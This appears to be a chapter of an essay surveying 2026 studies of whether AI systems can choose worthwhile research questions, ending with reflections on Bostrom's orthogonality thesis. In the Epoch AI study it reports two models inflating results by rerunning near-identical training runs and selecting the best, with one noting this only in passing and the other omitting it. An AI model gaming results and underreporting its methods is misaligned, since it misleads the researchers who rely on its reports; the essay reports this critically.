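It is easy to find examples of AI solving problems it was given. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. Mathematicians had long agreed that it was one of the most important open questions in their subject, so Claude did not have to work out that it was important.

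A month earlier OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189* (2026), the average budget was three hours of computing per question. Here too, people had written the questions down and decided which were the most interesting.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover what counts as winning. Doing so is closer to interpreting an assigned goal than solving a mathematics problem is, but the designer still chose each game's goal.

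### Research with the question supplied

Research problems usually have no designer who knows the answer. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to test whether models could rediscover a recent training technique. In this technique, called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on SDPO. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, and told it to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one.

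On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gains, apparently by reusing older methods. Its technique also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs. Suppose a technique does nothing, but scores typically vary by about one point from run to run. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average, and anyone who sees only that run will think the technique works. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out.

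Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly. Models that already know the idea have less need to invent anything, so the earlier models' poor results must be due partly to the difficulty of putting an idea into practice, and not only to a lack of ideas.

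Epoch's test also doesn't measure the ability to choose a goal. The researchers had already decided that a better training technique was worth having, and told the models how they would measure it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to write its own papers on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike its usual data. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for running the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

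They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses were much like the authors' early ideas. The agents went wrong mostly in the next step, when they tested the hypotheses on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples and dropped them after disappointing results.

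The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. Instead of trying more, it argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few methods does not show that every method will fail.

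The agents also had AI reviewers, which noticed many of the faults in their drafts that the human experts later criticised. But the reviewers listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. In Müller and Cannon's terms, they behaved like foot soldiers when the project needed a general. Like Dennett's robot R2D1, they had the important information but could not act on it.

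GPT-5.6 Sol, run with different software, failed in many of the same ways on the question about tables. But the evidence comes from only two questions. The graders had their own way of answering them and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and that they disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or something else. They also required each agent to finish with a paper, which may have encouraged an agent with no good results to write up its failures.

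### When the models choose the experiments

Other studies let models propose or choose research questions. The simplest way to grade their choices is to compare them with those of human researchers. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, showed eight models the aims and results of a recent project and two possible next steps. The project's researchers had recommended one of these steps, and the other came from a similar paper. Every model saw 80 such pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time.

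The models picked the authors' suggestion both times in 45 to 67.5 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Ten people who tried some of the pairs chose the authors' suggestion 61 per cent of the time. They saw each pair only once, so guessing would have given them 50 per cent, and we can't compare their result directly with the models' results.

The study also gives a good reason not to treat agreement with the authors as good judgement. A program that simply picked whichever suggestion was worded more like the project description would have matched the authors' choices in 80 per cent of pairs, more than any of the models did, without understanding the research.

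*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models with whole research communities. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers matched against what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models reached about 26 per cent of the human level in matching the papers people cited, and 18 per cent in matching their ideas. They often found the general directions people took but rarely the specific approaches.

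A low score here might mean that the models judged poorly, or that they had different ideas that were just as good. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to grading an idea against a single later paper, since that paper records only one of the paths the research could have taken. Wang, Yuan and colleagues ask models to state in advance what result would prove each proposal wrong, which makes it easier to judge whether the proposed test is any good.

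A better check is to run the experiments. In *rTaste* (2026), Art Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose five small experiments at a time, predict the results and rank the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then tried to carry out every experiment, including the lowest-ranked ones. The same two models ran the experiments for all six, a kind of control the art study lacked, so a model that was bad at running experiments could still get credit for proposing good ones.

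Of 415 experiments, AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. Most were not very adventurous. About 44 per cent matched an obvious next step that models had listed after reading only the original paper, and 5 per cent opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether working alone or in teams.

Proposing a sound experiment turned out to be different from proposing a worthwhile one. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as those of GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger model, but they were informative about the hypothesis only 38 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for Sol's. About three in five of the larger models' experiments were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five for the two smaller models. The two abilities can be measured separately, but in these models they seem to improve together.

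The larger models also differed from each other. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the original paper in non-obvious ways. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed far fewer of these, but the AI reviewers more often recommended a larger follow-up study for their experiments. Which models chose better therefore depends on whether we want surprising questions or ones that deserve more work.

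The models were less impressive at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. The auditors were also AI models, and two of them were among the six being tested, so the results partly reflect how models rate each other's proposals.

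Even human experts can misjudge research ideas before anyone tests them. Kanke recounts earlier work by Si and colleagues in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. The models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

### Whether practice could close the gap

Together, these studies suggest that AI in 2026 is better at solving well-defined problems than at deciding what to investigate and when to change course. Jaeger and colleagues might have predicted this, since they think that no algorithm can fully do what organisms do when they turn an ill-defined situation into a problem. A more ordinary explanation is that developers can reward a model millions of times for solving well-defined problems, because a computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in seconds. But it may take ten years to find out whether a research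 question was worth asking, and people may still disagree then.

If that is the reason, better feedback could close much of the gap. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas whose results on a public test were already known, and used them to train small models to predict which idea in each pair had done better. This gives a model practice in telling promising ideas from unpromising ones, but does not teach it which tests are worth doing well on. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could also provide the feedback. Their own reviewers rejected every draft, which might show good judgement or just a tendency to reject drafts regardless of quality.

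Agents are also improving quickly at research tasks that people assign them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate varied widely even among these assigned tasks, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing certain kinds of code.

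### Good taste and final goals

If machines always remained worse than people at finding good questions, that would be a serious weakness by Bostrom's definition of intelligence, because choosing good questions is usually a way of getting something else. A paperclip maximiser that needed stronger steel would have to decide which properties of metals to study, and if it chose badly it would make fewer paperclips. A measure of intelligence that left out this skill would be incomplete, but we could add it without asking whether paperclips are worth making. Of the three senses of discerning a goal, choosing good questions is mostly judging relevance.

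A human scientist who wants only fame may also have superb judgement about which questions are important, because answering important questions makes scientists famous.

The art students are a harder case, because a student who keeps rearranging a bunch of grapes and an old book may be finding out what he wants, like Maria planning her holiday, rather than looking for the best means to a drawing he already has in mind. None of the AI studies tested this, since their models were always trying to produce research that somebody else would value.

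A critic could also argue that the best problem-finders love their subject for its own sake, and that this love keeps them looking after others have settled for something easier. If nobody could find good problems without such love, an ability that intelligence requires would depend on having a particular final goal, which would count against the orthogonality thesis. The art study is compatible with this idea, since the students who spent longest choosing may have cared most about art, but it cannot show that caring is necessary. People get bored and tired, and may need to love a subject to stay with it for years. A machine whose final goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to keep searching if it expected the search to lead to more paperclips.
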